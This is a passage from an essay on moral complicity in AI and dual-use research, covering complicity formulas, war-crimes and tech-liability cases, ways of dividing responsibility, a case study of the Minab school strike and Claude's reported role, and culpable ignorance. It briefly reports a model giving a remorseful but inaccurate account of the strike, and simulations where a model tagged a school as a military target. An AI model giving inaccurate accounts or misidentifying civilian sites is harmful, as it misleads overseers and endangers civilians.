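The alignment researcher and the dataset builder get middling scores for responsibility because they acted freely but had only a vague idea of how others might misuse their work. The alignment researcher contributed more, since the training method matters more to the chatbot than one set of photographs does to the police system, but the persecution is worse than the censorship. Neither researcher shares the wrongdoer's purpose, so the second half of the formula adds nothing. The complicity scores are $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ for the alignment researcher and $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.09$ for the dataset builder.

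The engineer knows who the customer is and what it wants. She scores $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.567$ for her contribution. She doesn't hate the minority, but she wants the system to find its members to help her team win the next contract, so she scores another $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. If her employer had threatened to fire her, and that lowered her responsibility factor to 0.4, her total would fall from about 0.84 to about 0.37, still roughly four times the dataset builder's score.

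### Does the score measure anything?

The engineer's score is by far the highest, which seems right, but the numbers were chosen by hand. If the alignment researcher's contribution were 0.5 instead of 0.4, her score would rise to 0.10, above the dataset builder's. Nobody knows how to find out which figure is correct.

People who agree on who contributed more could still disagree about the scale. Suppose someone squares all the contribution factors. The order stays the same, with the engineer highest and the dataset builder lowest, so the new numbers describe the same judgments about who contributed more. But the alignment researcher's overall score is now 0.032 and the dataset builder's is 0.018, so their overall scores have swapped places. Multiplying the factors makes sense only if a contribution of 0.4 is twice as large as one of 0.2, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

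Adding shared purpose also causes problems. In Reagle's version, the badness of the wrong does not affect that part of the formula, so someone who fully shared a shoplifter's aims would get as much blame for sharing them as someone who fully shared a torturer's, unless the scale for $SP$ already accounted for how bad the aims were. The formula would also blame a person who shared the torturer's aims but contributed nothing. Lepora and Goodin would not call such a person complicit, so the formula has to apply only to contributors.

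The engineer's ranking as the most blameworthy is much more secure, because she equals or exceeds the other two on every factor. She would come first on any scale where more of each factor means more blame, so this comparison doesn't need numbers. Lepora and Goodin offer their formula as a rule of thumb for making decisions, and it works best as a list of factors to compare. It should not decide close cases in which one researcher knew more and the other contributed more.

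The engineer's score may be too low. If she had made the police force's plan her own, she would be a co-principal, like Reagle's consultants. She would then bear full responsibility, and the formula would no longer apply to her.

### Wrong in one respect, right overall

Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself, but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

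Their examples come from humanitarian work. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled with the refugees and took control of the camps. Aid organisations could not feed the refugees without also helping the people who ran the camps. Doctors who treat prisoners between torture sessions face a similar choice, since treatment may make a prisoner well enough to be tortured again.

Lepora and Goodin argue that an aid worker in such a camp can be complicit even if she only wants to feed hungry people. In a passage that Reagle quotes, they say it is better to admit to choosing a lesser evil than to deny any wrong "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure".

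This differs from the usual idea of justification, on which a justified act is not wrong at all, and from Mellema's view that an accomplice is always to blame. If Lepora and Goodin are right, the UN staff who registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh could have been justified in registering them for aid and still have reason to regret their part in the disclosure to Myanmar and to do something about it.

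But this can make it too easy to excuse oneself. A researcher could admit complicity, call it a lesser evil and carry on as before. The admission has value only if she has compared the harm with a real alternative and keeps looking for ways to contribute less to it.

### Too few people or too many

An obvious objection to Kutz is that he seems to let the publishing researcher off completely. Suppose she knew a persecuting police force was waiting for her paper, and she posted it anyway because she wanted the credit, with no wish to take part in anything the police did. Most people would think she had done something seriously wrong, but it is hard to find a participatory intention in her act.

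Kutz's defenders could reply that the researcher may be to blame for her own recklessness without being complicit. A driver who leaves a car running outside a bank that is obviously being robbed is reckless, even if he has not joined the robbers. This reply is reasonable, but whether the researcher was reckless still depends on what the police were likely to do with the paper. A charge of recklessness would therefore include much of what people mean by complicity.

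The opposite objection applies to Lepora and Goodin's account, which seems to count nearly everyone as complicit. Almost any knowledge is dual use, so the people who wrote the police force's operating system could count as complicit in the tracking, and so could the people who taught its engineers mathematics.

Lepora and Goodin can answer that complicity comes in degrees. The mathematics teacher contributed only distantly and knew hardly anything about the result, so the teacher's blame would be too small to mention. Their formula works for one wrong at a time, but a successful method may contribute to thousands. If blame adds up, a careful researcher whose free software became popular could end up with more of it than an engineer who knowingly helped one brutal police force. That seems absurd, but so does ignoring all but one of the wrongs. The formula also leaves out the people the software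 helped.

Researchers would probably do better to use Lepora and Goodin's broad definition to decide what deserves attention, and to accuse only people who knew something fairly specific. A researcher who knows that her field helps persecutors in some general way has a reason to find out more. Once she knows which police force is asking for her code, she can no longer compare herself to the mathematics teacher.

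### Purpose or knowledge in the law

Courts have disagreed on a similar question. Some have held that a person is complicit in an international crime only if they act for the purpose of helping it happen, which is close to Kutz's view. Others have held that knowing one is helping is enough.

A standard example is the trial of Bruno Tesch, who owned a German pest-control firm, his deputy Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. A British military court tried them in Hamburg in March 1946. The firm supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin, which was protective work in wartime because lice spread disease. But the SS also used the gas to murder people in concentration camps, and by early 1944 nearly two tons a month were going to Auschwitz.

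According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report, *The Zyklon B Case*, a former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had seen a travel report in which Tesch recorded a conversation about killing Jews with Zyklon B. The bookkeeper said that Tesch had suggested using the same method as for vermin and had offered to train the SS. A typist said that Tesch had told her about the killings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

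The defence argued that supplying something with legitimate uses could not be a war crime unless the supplier meant it for killing. But the court's legal adviser told its members they had to be sure that the victims included Allied nationals whom the SS had killed with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not say they also had to be sure that the accused wanted anyone to die. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged.

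The court acquitted Drosihn. The adviser had pointed out that he held a junior position and asked whether he could have influenced or stopped the deliveries. If he could not have, nothing he knew could make him guilty. Many junior researchers are in a similar position when they learn that their employer is selling to a bad customer, although some of them, unlike Drosihn, built the product.

Tesch is more like a researcher who keeps updating her code for a user she knows to be a persecutor than one who has published and moved on. The prosecutors said he had gone on supplying the gas after he knew about the murders, and he could have stopped at any time. A researcher usually learns about misuse after she has lost control of her work.

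Several decades later, American judges disagreed about what cases like this had established when they interpreted the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law. Appeals courts in two regions required purpose, partly because the treaty that created the International Criminal Court covers those who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. A court in a third required only knowledge.

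In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also chose knowledge as the standard. It reasoned that nearly all the international tribunals since the Second World War had used that standard, and that the treaty was a political compromise that did not claim to state the general law. It also found the word "purpose" unclear. Elsewhere, the treaty counts a person as intending a result if she knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events, which is hardly different from knowledge.

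The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. They said that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, had designed a surveillance system called the Golden Shield that helped Chinese officials find and torture them. Cisco replied that police could use its tools lawfully, but the judges did not think this was enough. They cited a ruling that even harmless items such as satellite phones can help people commit crimes, and cases in which courts had convicted men for identifying victims to their killers. They held that a helper does not have to know exactly which crime will follow if she is aware that one of several probably will.

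The knowledge test still requires that the helper's assistance have a substantial effect on the crime, and that she be aware of a substantial likelihood that it will. A researcher who knew only that someone might misuse a paper would probably not meet it. The test is stricter than Lepora and Goodin's, which also includes people who didn't know but should have.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court took a narrow view of what counts as helping a terrorist group. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on a Turkish nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). They argued that the companies had helped the group by letting it recruit, raise money and spread its views on their platforms (Mayer Brown, 2023). The law they sued under covers people who knowingly provide substantial assistance, and the justices unanimously read this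 to require "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. It was not enough that the group had used the platforms and that the companies had done little to stop it (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*).

That ruling helps a researcher who releases a general-purpose tool, because she is in much the same position as the platforms. It is less helpful to an engineer who adapts a tool for one customer. An engineer who knows what the customer plans and changes the product to make the plan work looks much more like a participant.

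The Cisco case could have tested this. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), described allegations that company files called Falun Gong followers "viruses" and promised to meet the Chinese authorities' aims, and that engineers in San Jose supported and expanded the system. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* that the Associated Press reviewed a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. If the allegations are true, the company knew who the system was aimed at and what the authorities wanted to do to them.

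No court has decided whether they are true. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the suit by six votes to three, holding that judges may not create new grounds for suing over violations of international law. It also held that a separate law on torture does not cover people who merely aid torturers. The majority did not decide between purpose and knowledge, although the plaintiffs' *Brief in Opposition* (2025) had listed that question.

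David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had supported the plaintiffs, criticized the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). He said the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Instead, they ruled out such claims however strong the evidence. Cisco's victory therefore doesn't show that its engineers did nothing wrong. Since hardly any suits of this kind can now go ahead, American courts may never decide whether someone who knowingly adapts a product for persecutors, but only wants the sale, has aided them.

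## How should responsibility be divided when thousands contributed?

Complicity is easiest to judge when there is one contributor and one wrongdoer, such as a gas supplier and the SS. But thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system. They write the text it learns from, rate its answers, build its safeguards and connect it to a customer's software. If each did a small part, it can seem that nobody is to blame for what the system does.

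### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. He argued that so many officials shape a policy that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by what they contributed, what they knew and how freely they acted. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, because senior officials often can't control what happens below them. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible without distinguishing between its members, because that tends to let the worst of them off lightly.

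In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. Programmers, managers, the manufacturer and hospital staff had all played some part. She described four barriers to holding anyone accountable in cases like this:

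- Many hands: so many people work on a system that it is hard to trace a failure to any of them.
- Bugs: people treat software errors as inevitable, so they stop asking who should have caught them.
- Blaming the computer: people treat the machine as the culprit and look no further.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights of an owner but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for failures.

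Nissenbaum thought accountability was still possible despite these barriers. She wanted clearer standards of care, and wanted some software producers to compensate victims even if nobody could prove fault. But she kept compensation separate from accountability, because a company can pay a victim without anyone finding out who did wrong.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) studied AI agents that break into computer systems to test their defences. They argue that the ethical problems of older tools could often be assigned to identifiable people, but that responsibility for agents spreads across users, model providers, the developers who connect a model to its tools, and the companies that deploy the result.

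### Everyone responsible by default

In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a way to assign responsibility for harms that emerge from many small acts, none of which looks wrong by itself. He suggested tracing the network of people whose actions led to the harm and, by default, holding every one of them fully responsible, whatever they intended. There may be reasons to exempt someone. If everyone knows the rule in advance, each person has a reason to watch what the others are doing. The aim is to get the network to behave better, and the process is repeated until it does.

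On Floridi's account, no one's responsibility shrinks when more people join, so contributors can't take comfort in being one of thousands. But the account seems to describe liability rather than blame. Floridi would probably accept much of this objection, since he called his idea "faultless responsibility" and borrowed from laws that make companies pay for faulty products even if they took every reasonable care.

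Still, it limits what his proposal can do. A contractor who once ranked two summaries of a news story would be as responsible for a model's later misuse as the official who ordered it. That is tolerable if it means only that both should help prevent a repeat, but it would be grossly unfair as a judgement of what they deserve. The incentive also works only on people who can see and influence what others in the network are doing, and the contractor can't see what a defence ministry is doing.

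### Joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller offers a narrower account in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. He thinks collective responsibility is joint responsibility, which individuals hold together. It arises when several people act towards a shared end, each doing their part on the condition that the others do theirs. They are jointly responsible for what they do if it is morally significant or has foreseeable effects that are.

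Miller imagines five men who each stab a sixth man once, killing him. No single stab was necessary or sufficient for the death, but each man is fully responsible for it. In contrast, each scientist who helped map the human genome made a tiny contribution to a vast project over many years, and Miller thinks people in that position may have only minimal responsibility for what results. Someone with a small causal role can still be fully responsible if their institution had already made them fully responsible. This might apply to the members of a committee whose job was to catch the danger.

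Most safety researchers are more like the genome scientists than the stabbers. On Kutz's view, they share an end with their colleagues but not with a stranger who misuses their work. Miller also thinks responsibility may shrink when someone else's actions come between the research and the harm. It may disappear if the harm was unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices.

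But Miller argues that in many dual-use cases, researchers share responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions. This matters in a large laboratory, because people who can't prevent a harm alone may be able to prevent it together. One engineer has little hope of making her company investigate its customers, but two hundred engineers might succeed. Competition makes this harder, because a company may give its commercial interests too much weight if it expects a less scrupulous rival to go ahead anyway.

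### Blaming the organisation itself

Miller holds that all of the responsibility belongs to individuals. Other philosophers, including Peter French and later Christian List and Philip Pettit, think an organisation can itself be to blame. List and Pettit argue that a group's procedures can lead it to a judgement that most of its members reject.

Suppose an AI company's policy is to sell a model to a customer only if the model resists misuse and the customer has people checking its output. Three reviewers consider the sale:

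| | Does the model resist misuse? | Are the customer's checks adequate? | Should the company sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each condition, both pass and the sale goes ahead, even though two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. If the customer then hurts someone, reviewers B and C can truthfully say they thought the sale was a mistake, but the company can't, because it made the sale and chose the voting procedure. Pettit thinks that if nobody could blame organisations, people would have an incentive to set them up so that no individual was ever at fault.

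Critics reply that an organisation has no feelings, so it can't feel guilt, and that a fine may fall on employees or shareholders who had no say. Blaming the company doesn't clear everyone inside it. If reviewer B noticed that the procedure would approve a sale most reviewers opposed, and kept quiet, she can be criticised whatever happens to the company.

### Four ways to divide one harm

One could try to settle these questions by calculating each person's share. Suppose one team built a base model, two other teams worked on aligning it, and the resulting product hurt people. The product needed the base model, but either alignment team's work alone would have made the model usable.

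Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, under which a contribution is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a harmful product was built from a base model by two alignment teams, either of which would have been enough. Under this test, the base-model team gets all the responsibility, because there would have been no product without its model. Each alignment team gets none, because the other could have done the work alone, even though nobody would have been hurt if both had refused.

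Some legal theorists fix this by counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. The base model and the first alignment team's work were together sufficient, but the base model alone was not, so the first team counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second team. But this test only separates causes from non-causes, without determining each contributor's share of responsibility.

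One could simply divide the harm equally, with a third for each team. Or one could use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the teams join the project one at a time, in a random order, and that the team whose arrival first makes the harm possible gets all the responsibility for that order. There are six possible orders:

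| Order of joining | Who makes the harm possible |
|---|---|
| Base model, team 1, team 2 | Team 1 |
| Base model, team 2, team 1 | Team 2 |
| Team 1, base model, team 2 | Base model |
| Team 2, base model, team 1 | Base model |
| Team 1, team 2, base model | Base model |
| Team 2, team 1, base model | Base model |

The base-model team makes the difference in four orders out of six, so its share is 2/3. Each alignment team does so in one, so each gets 1/6. The general formula is

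$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out contributor $i$. The value $v(S)$ is 1 if that group could have produced the harm alone and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$ does. Team 1 makes a difference only when the base-model team has joined and team 2 has not, and the chance of that is $1! \times 1!/3! = 1/6$.

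| Rule | Base-model team | Alignment team 1 | Alignment team 2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | All | None | None | Whether removing this contribution alone would have prevented the harm |
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | How many contributors there were |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How much difference a contribution makes, averaged over every order |
| Floridi's default | All | All | All | Whether someone belonged to the network that produced the harm |

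None of these rules depends on what anyone knew. Suppose alignment team 1 had read the customer's plan to hurt people, while the customer had told team 2 that the product was a maths tutor for children. Team 1 would be more to blame, but the numbers in the table would stay the same.

The rules for calculating shares have other odd results. Equal shares depend on how contributors are counted. If the base-model team splits into a data team and a training team, there are four contributors instead of three, and its combined share rises from a third to a half although nobody has done anything different. The Shapley value depends on how many others could have done the same job, which may be acceptable for splitting a bill but is a strange basis for assigning guilt. With nine interchangeable alignment teams instead of two, the base-model team's share rises to 9/10 and each alignment team's falls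 to 1/90. A team could therefore reduce its share by teaching its methods to others, even though this would make the harm harder to prevent.

### Parfit's objection to shares

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the "share-of-the-total view", on which each person who helps produce an outcome is responsible for a fraction of it.

In one of Derek Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise them. Three people are on their way. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, which divides the lives saved equally among the rescuers, you should join the rescue because you would save 25 lives instead of ten. But then the ten people would die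 and no extra miner would live. The view leads to the worse choice because it counts lives that the others would have saved without you.

Dividing responsibility into shares can also make serious wrongs look trivial. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. In the alignment example, the two teams could have prevented the harm only by both refusing.

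Someone who adds a little to a large harm is not necessarily as bad as a torturer. The torturers know what the others are doing and what the result will be, while a member of an alignment team may know neither. Parfit's argument rules out only the excuse that her share was small.

### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike killed people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died. Many critics blamed Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the US military was using within Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System.

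Satellite images and video establish some of what happened. The New York Times (2026) found that the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base and was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike it had public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. The newspaper also verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base that day, and the United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks.

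The account of how the school became a target comes mostly from anonymous officials. They told the Times in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied old data labelling the building as military, and that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used it to set the missile's coordinates. Other agencies had newer images, but apparently nobody used them to check. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note saying the site was a school. In July three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

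People still disagree about whether AI contributed. The officials who spoke to the Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again a day or two before the strike. But in September, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site.

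These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have recommended a building that analysts had mislabelled years earlier. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that the software let officers select targets faster than they could check them. On that view, people made the original mistake, and the software made it less likely that anyone would catch it in time.

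Claude's part is harder to establish. The Times wrote that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Defense One calls it an add-on, because Maven's main functions predate large language models. But a senior Pentagon official has said it was a shock to discover how much the department relied on Anthropic's AI (Fortune, 2026). Even heavy reliance across the department would not show that Claude was needed for this strike. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has also said in court that it used Grok, a rival model, to enable strikes on Iran.

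Nobody outside the investigation seems to know whether anyone used Claude on this particular target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. In November the testing company Vals AI ran simulations in which a newer Claude model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result casts doubt on Albergotti's view that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, but it is not evidence of what an older model did in February.

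### Someone who trained the model to be safe

A researcher at Anthropic might have spent years making Claude more honest and less willing to help with dangerous requests. Scientific American reported that the company had ruled out two military uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Amodei, said the reported military use of Claude did not violate company policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

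If that is right, the military stayed within the rules she had helped to build. But the rule about human decisions offers little protection if the humans rely on the wrong data or have no time to question it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review a target.

Her own work may have had nothing to do with the mistake. If an officer had asked Claude to summarise the file on the Minab compound, and the file described the school as a military building, an honest and accurate summary would have repeated the error. Catching it would have taken a different kind of safety feature, such as an automatic comparison with public maps. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

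If nobody used Claude on the target, she did not contribute directly to the strike. If someone did, Floridi's default would make her fully responsible, along with the analyst who left the old label in the database and the officer who approved the strike. She might then owe some help in finding out what went wrong, but it would be absurd to blame all three equally. On Miller's account she did not take part in the strike, because she did not share its planners' aims. She may share some responsibility with her colleagues for a company that can't tell whether its product helped kill 120 children. Military secrecy may explain why it can't, but the people who negotiated the company's military work could have anticipated that secrecy and had far more control over that work than she did.

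On the evidence so far, it would be unfair to blame her for the deaths. Whether she should have worked for a company that supplied the military doesn't depend on what happened in Minab.

The military could also have made this mistake without her. In 1999 the CIA relied on outdated maps and gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Planners assumed the CIA had checked the site, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. No language model was involved, but each group relied on another to check the location.

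### Blaming the model

After the Minab strike, some people questioned Claude itself. According to The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, it expressed remorse but placed the school in Tehran, a 16-hour drive away, and wrongly stated that 170 children had died. The apology contained no information about who had used the model or for what.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that blaming a model hides the people whose judgement it carries. The paper traces that judgement to four main sources:

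- the data that people wrote and collected
- the rankings that raters gave to the model's answers
- the written principles, or constitution, that its developer trained it to follow
- the thresholds at which the developer requires stronger safeguards.

The first three shape how the model behaves, and the fourth determines which safeguards surround it. Singhal compares training to building a speed bump, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. An engineer who wants drivers to slow down can build that instruction into concrete, which keeps working after the engineer leaves. Similarly, a model applies people's judgements in situations they never see. Training can also change those judgements, so the model may do things that none of its contributors expected.

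The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible part has a conscience. A well-trained model may refuse an openly harmful request, but it can't determine on its own what its user intends or what other software will do with its answer. When something goes wrong, the developer may add another safeguard to the model while the people who chose how to use it are overlooked. Singhal doesn't claim that safeguards are useless, but leaves open how well they work.

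Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability combine when a model fails, because thousands of people shaped it and blaming the model is easier than finding them. But tracing the failure back to everyone behind the model could leave too many people to hold responsible, since the training data alone may include the work of millions. Singhal proposes holding people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Someone whose old blog post ended up in the training data had none of these. A safety researcher had some knowledge and perhaps a little authority, while an executive who approved the model's military use had more of both.

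Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Singhal cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. An intelligence analyst could take the blame for Minab in this way if the software's speed, or pressure from commanders, left no time to check. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes might catch the next mislabelled school, but they will also add people and software to the process.

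Singhal recommends that incident reports record who made the decisions, as well as what the model did. A useful report on Minab would identify who was supposed to update the school's record, who decided that old intelligence didn't need rechecking, and who cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. It would also establish whether anyone had used Claude.

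## How much should a researcher have foreseen?

Researchers whose work has contributed to a harm often say they had no idea it could happen. Ekins and Urbina said this about the years they spent building toxicity models. Ignorance can excuse people, but some ignorance is culpable, meaning the person deserves blame for not knowing. Philosophers disagree about how common culpable ignorance is, and on one view it is very rare.

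### The case for excusing almost everyone

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance resulted from an earlier act she knew was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument step by step.

Suppose a chemist puts a toxicity model online without considering that someone could reverse it to design poisons, and a poisoner does. She did not know she was helping a poisoner, so she is to blame for helping only if she is to blame for not knowing. People can't simply decide what to believe, so if she is to blame for her ignorance, it must be because of something she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping a workshop on security.

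The same question then comes up about the workshop. If she skipped it without realising that it mattered, she is to blame for skipping it only if she was to blame for not realising. The questions stop only at a moment when she did something she consciously believed was wrong, all things considered. She can be to blame for what followed only if there was such a moment, for example if she thought "I really ought to go to this" and went to the pub instead.

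Zimmerman and Rosen accept that this would overturn many, perhaps most, everyday judgements of blame. Rosen adds that it would be very hard to tell whether any particular wrong began with a knowing fault.

They apply the argument to moral mistakes as well as factual ones, so it also covers researchers who saw a risk and took it. A flu researcher may know that her virus could escape but sincerely believe that the benefits justify making it. On the strict view, she is excused even if she is badly mistaken, unless she knowingly did something wrong earlier, such as refusing to read a critic's paper because she feared it was right. A colleague who thought about the question for only five minutes would be just as blameless, as long as he honestly believed that was enough. This is hard to accept, because people who rarely question themselves would almost never be to blame.

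### Careless without knowing it

Most philosophers think the argument goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. Some, such as Alexander Guerrero, change it only slightly. He thinks a person can be to blame if she was unsure whether her act was permissible and did it anyway. His view would cover a researcher who felt uneasy about a paper and put the thought aside, but not Ekins and Urbina before 2020, if they really had no such thought.

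FitzPatrick goes further in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*. He thinks people are culpable for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to know better, given their abilities and opportunities, but didn't because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. This holds even if they never noticed the vice. Neil Levy objects that it is unfair to expect a dismissive person to change, because she sees no reason to listen to her critics, so nothing in her own reasoning would lead her to do so. His objection is less persuasive when applied to professionals. A scientist who thinks ethics talks are a waste of time still has colleagues, funders and journals telling her otherwise, and she knows that part of her job is to take criticism seriously.

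Other philosophers think a person can be to blame for a lapse even if it doesn't reflect a vice. In an example from George Sher, a mother leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute keeps her there for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She loves the dog and had no reason to expect a delay, but many people would still blame her because she could and should have remembered. On this view, a person is to blame for a lapse if her obligations required her to be aware of something, she was able to become aware of it, and she faced no serious obstacle to doing so.

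Ekins and Urbina clearly could have thought of reversing the score, since doing so is trivial for people who design such software. Whether they should have thought of it depends on what their job required, which we can't determine from Sher's example.

Some philosophers also deny that ignorance of right and wrong excuses anyone who knows the facts. They think an engineer who knows that the police will use her system to hunt a minority, and sees nothing wrong with it, shows contempt for those people even if nobody taught her better. Rosen would excuse her if her upbringing had left her blamelessly unaware that it was wrong. But most researchers who plead ignorance mean that they missed a fact, so this dispute affects few of them.

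### Recklessness and negligence

A person is negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in her position would have noticed. She is reckless if she notices the risk and takes it without a good enough reason. On the strict view, negligent people are almost never to blame, but Heather Douglas thinks scientists can be to blame for both negligence and recklessness.

In Upworthy Science, she argues that everyone has to think about the possible unintended effects of their actions, and that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else. She recognises that demanding work can absorb scientists so completely that they think only about their goal, but she points out that some do consider other effects. Researchers working on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, modelled what would happen if a drive reached populations it was not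 meant for. Some then backed away from particular uses.

Douglas's definition of recklessness doesn't mention good reasons for taking a risk, but they can affect whether someone is reckless. A researcher might foresee a misuse, find no way to make it less likely, and go ahead because the work will probably save many lives. The researcher has done nothing to reduce the risk, but isn't reckless if she is right about the benefits. A paragraph about misuse at the end of a paper also doesn't show that someone took the risk seriously.

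The distinction between recklessness and negligence helps to sort the cases. Fouchier and Kawaoka knew they were making a more transmissible virus, so they were either justified or reckless, not negligent. Ekins and Urbina were at worst negligent until the Swiss invitation. The InstructGPT researchers wrote in 2022 that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse, so they were aware of that danger.

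### Koepsell against neutral science

Scientific isolationists would reject this whole discussion because they think only the people who apply research are responsible for how it is used. They often argue that science is neutral and that researchers have a duty to investigate everything. The philosopher David Koepsell criticizes this position in *On Genies and Bottles*, an article in TU Delft's *Philosophical Ethics*.

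Koepsell compares the argument that only the person who misuses research is to blame to the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He agrees that only people can be guilty, but that doesn't show that the last person to act is the only guilty one, and even in the United States private citizens can't legally own a nuclear bomb. He also agrees that governments should be wary of policing research, but researchers can still be criticized for work that isn't regulated. People rightly distrust a lawyer who lies, even if the lie injures no one.

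One of his examples is smallpox. The United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples of the virus after the disease was eradicated. In 1999 the governments holding the samples came close to destroying them, but some scientists objected because they wanted to keep studying the virus. They had helped decide what would happen to something very dangerous, so they could hardly claim that such decisions belonged only to politicians.

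Koepsell also draws on the history of medical experiments. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine by trying to infect a child with smallpox. Rules protecting experimental subjects came much later, after doctors had badly abused people. Koepsell suspects that most lapses came from a failure to reflect. He wants researchers to extend the principles behind those rules (respect for persons, doing good, and justice) to everyone their work might affect.

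The comparison shows that an entire profession can overlook an obvious moral question for a long time. It has limits, though, because Jenner could see the child he was endangering, while a virologist can't see the victims of a future attack that someone else would have to plan.

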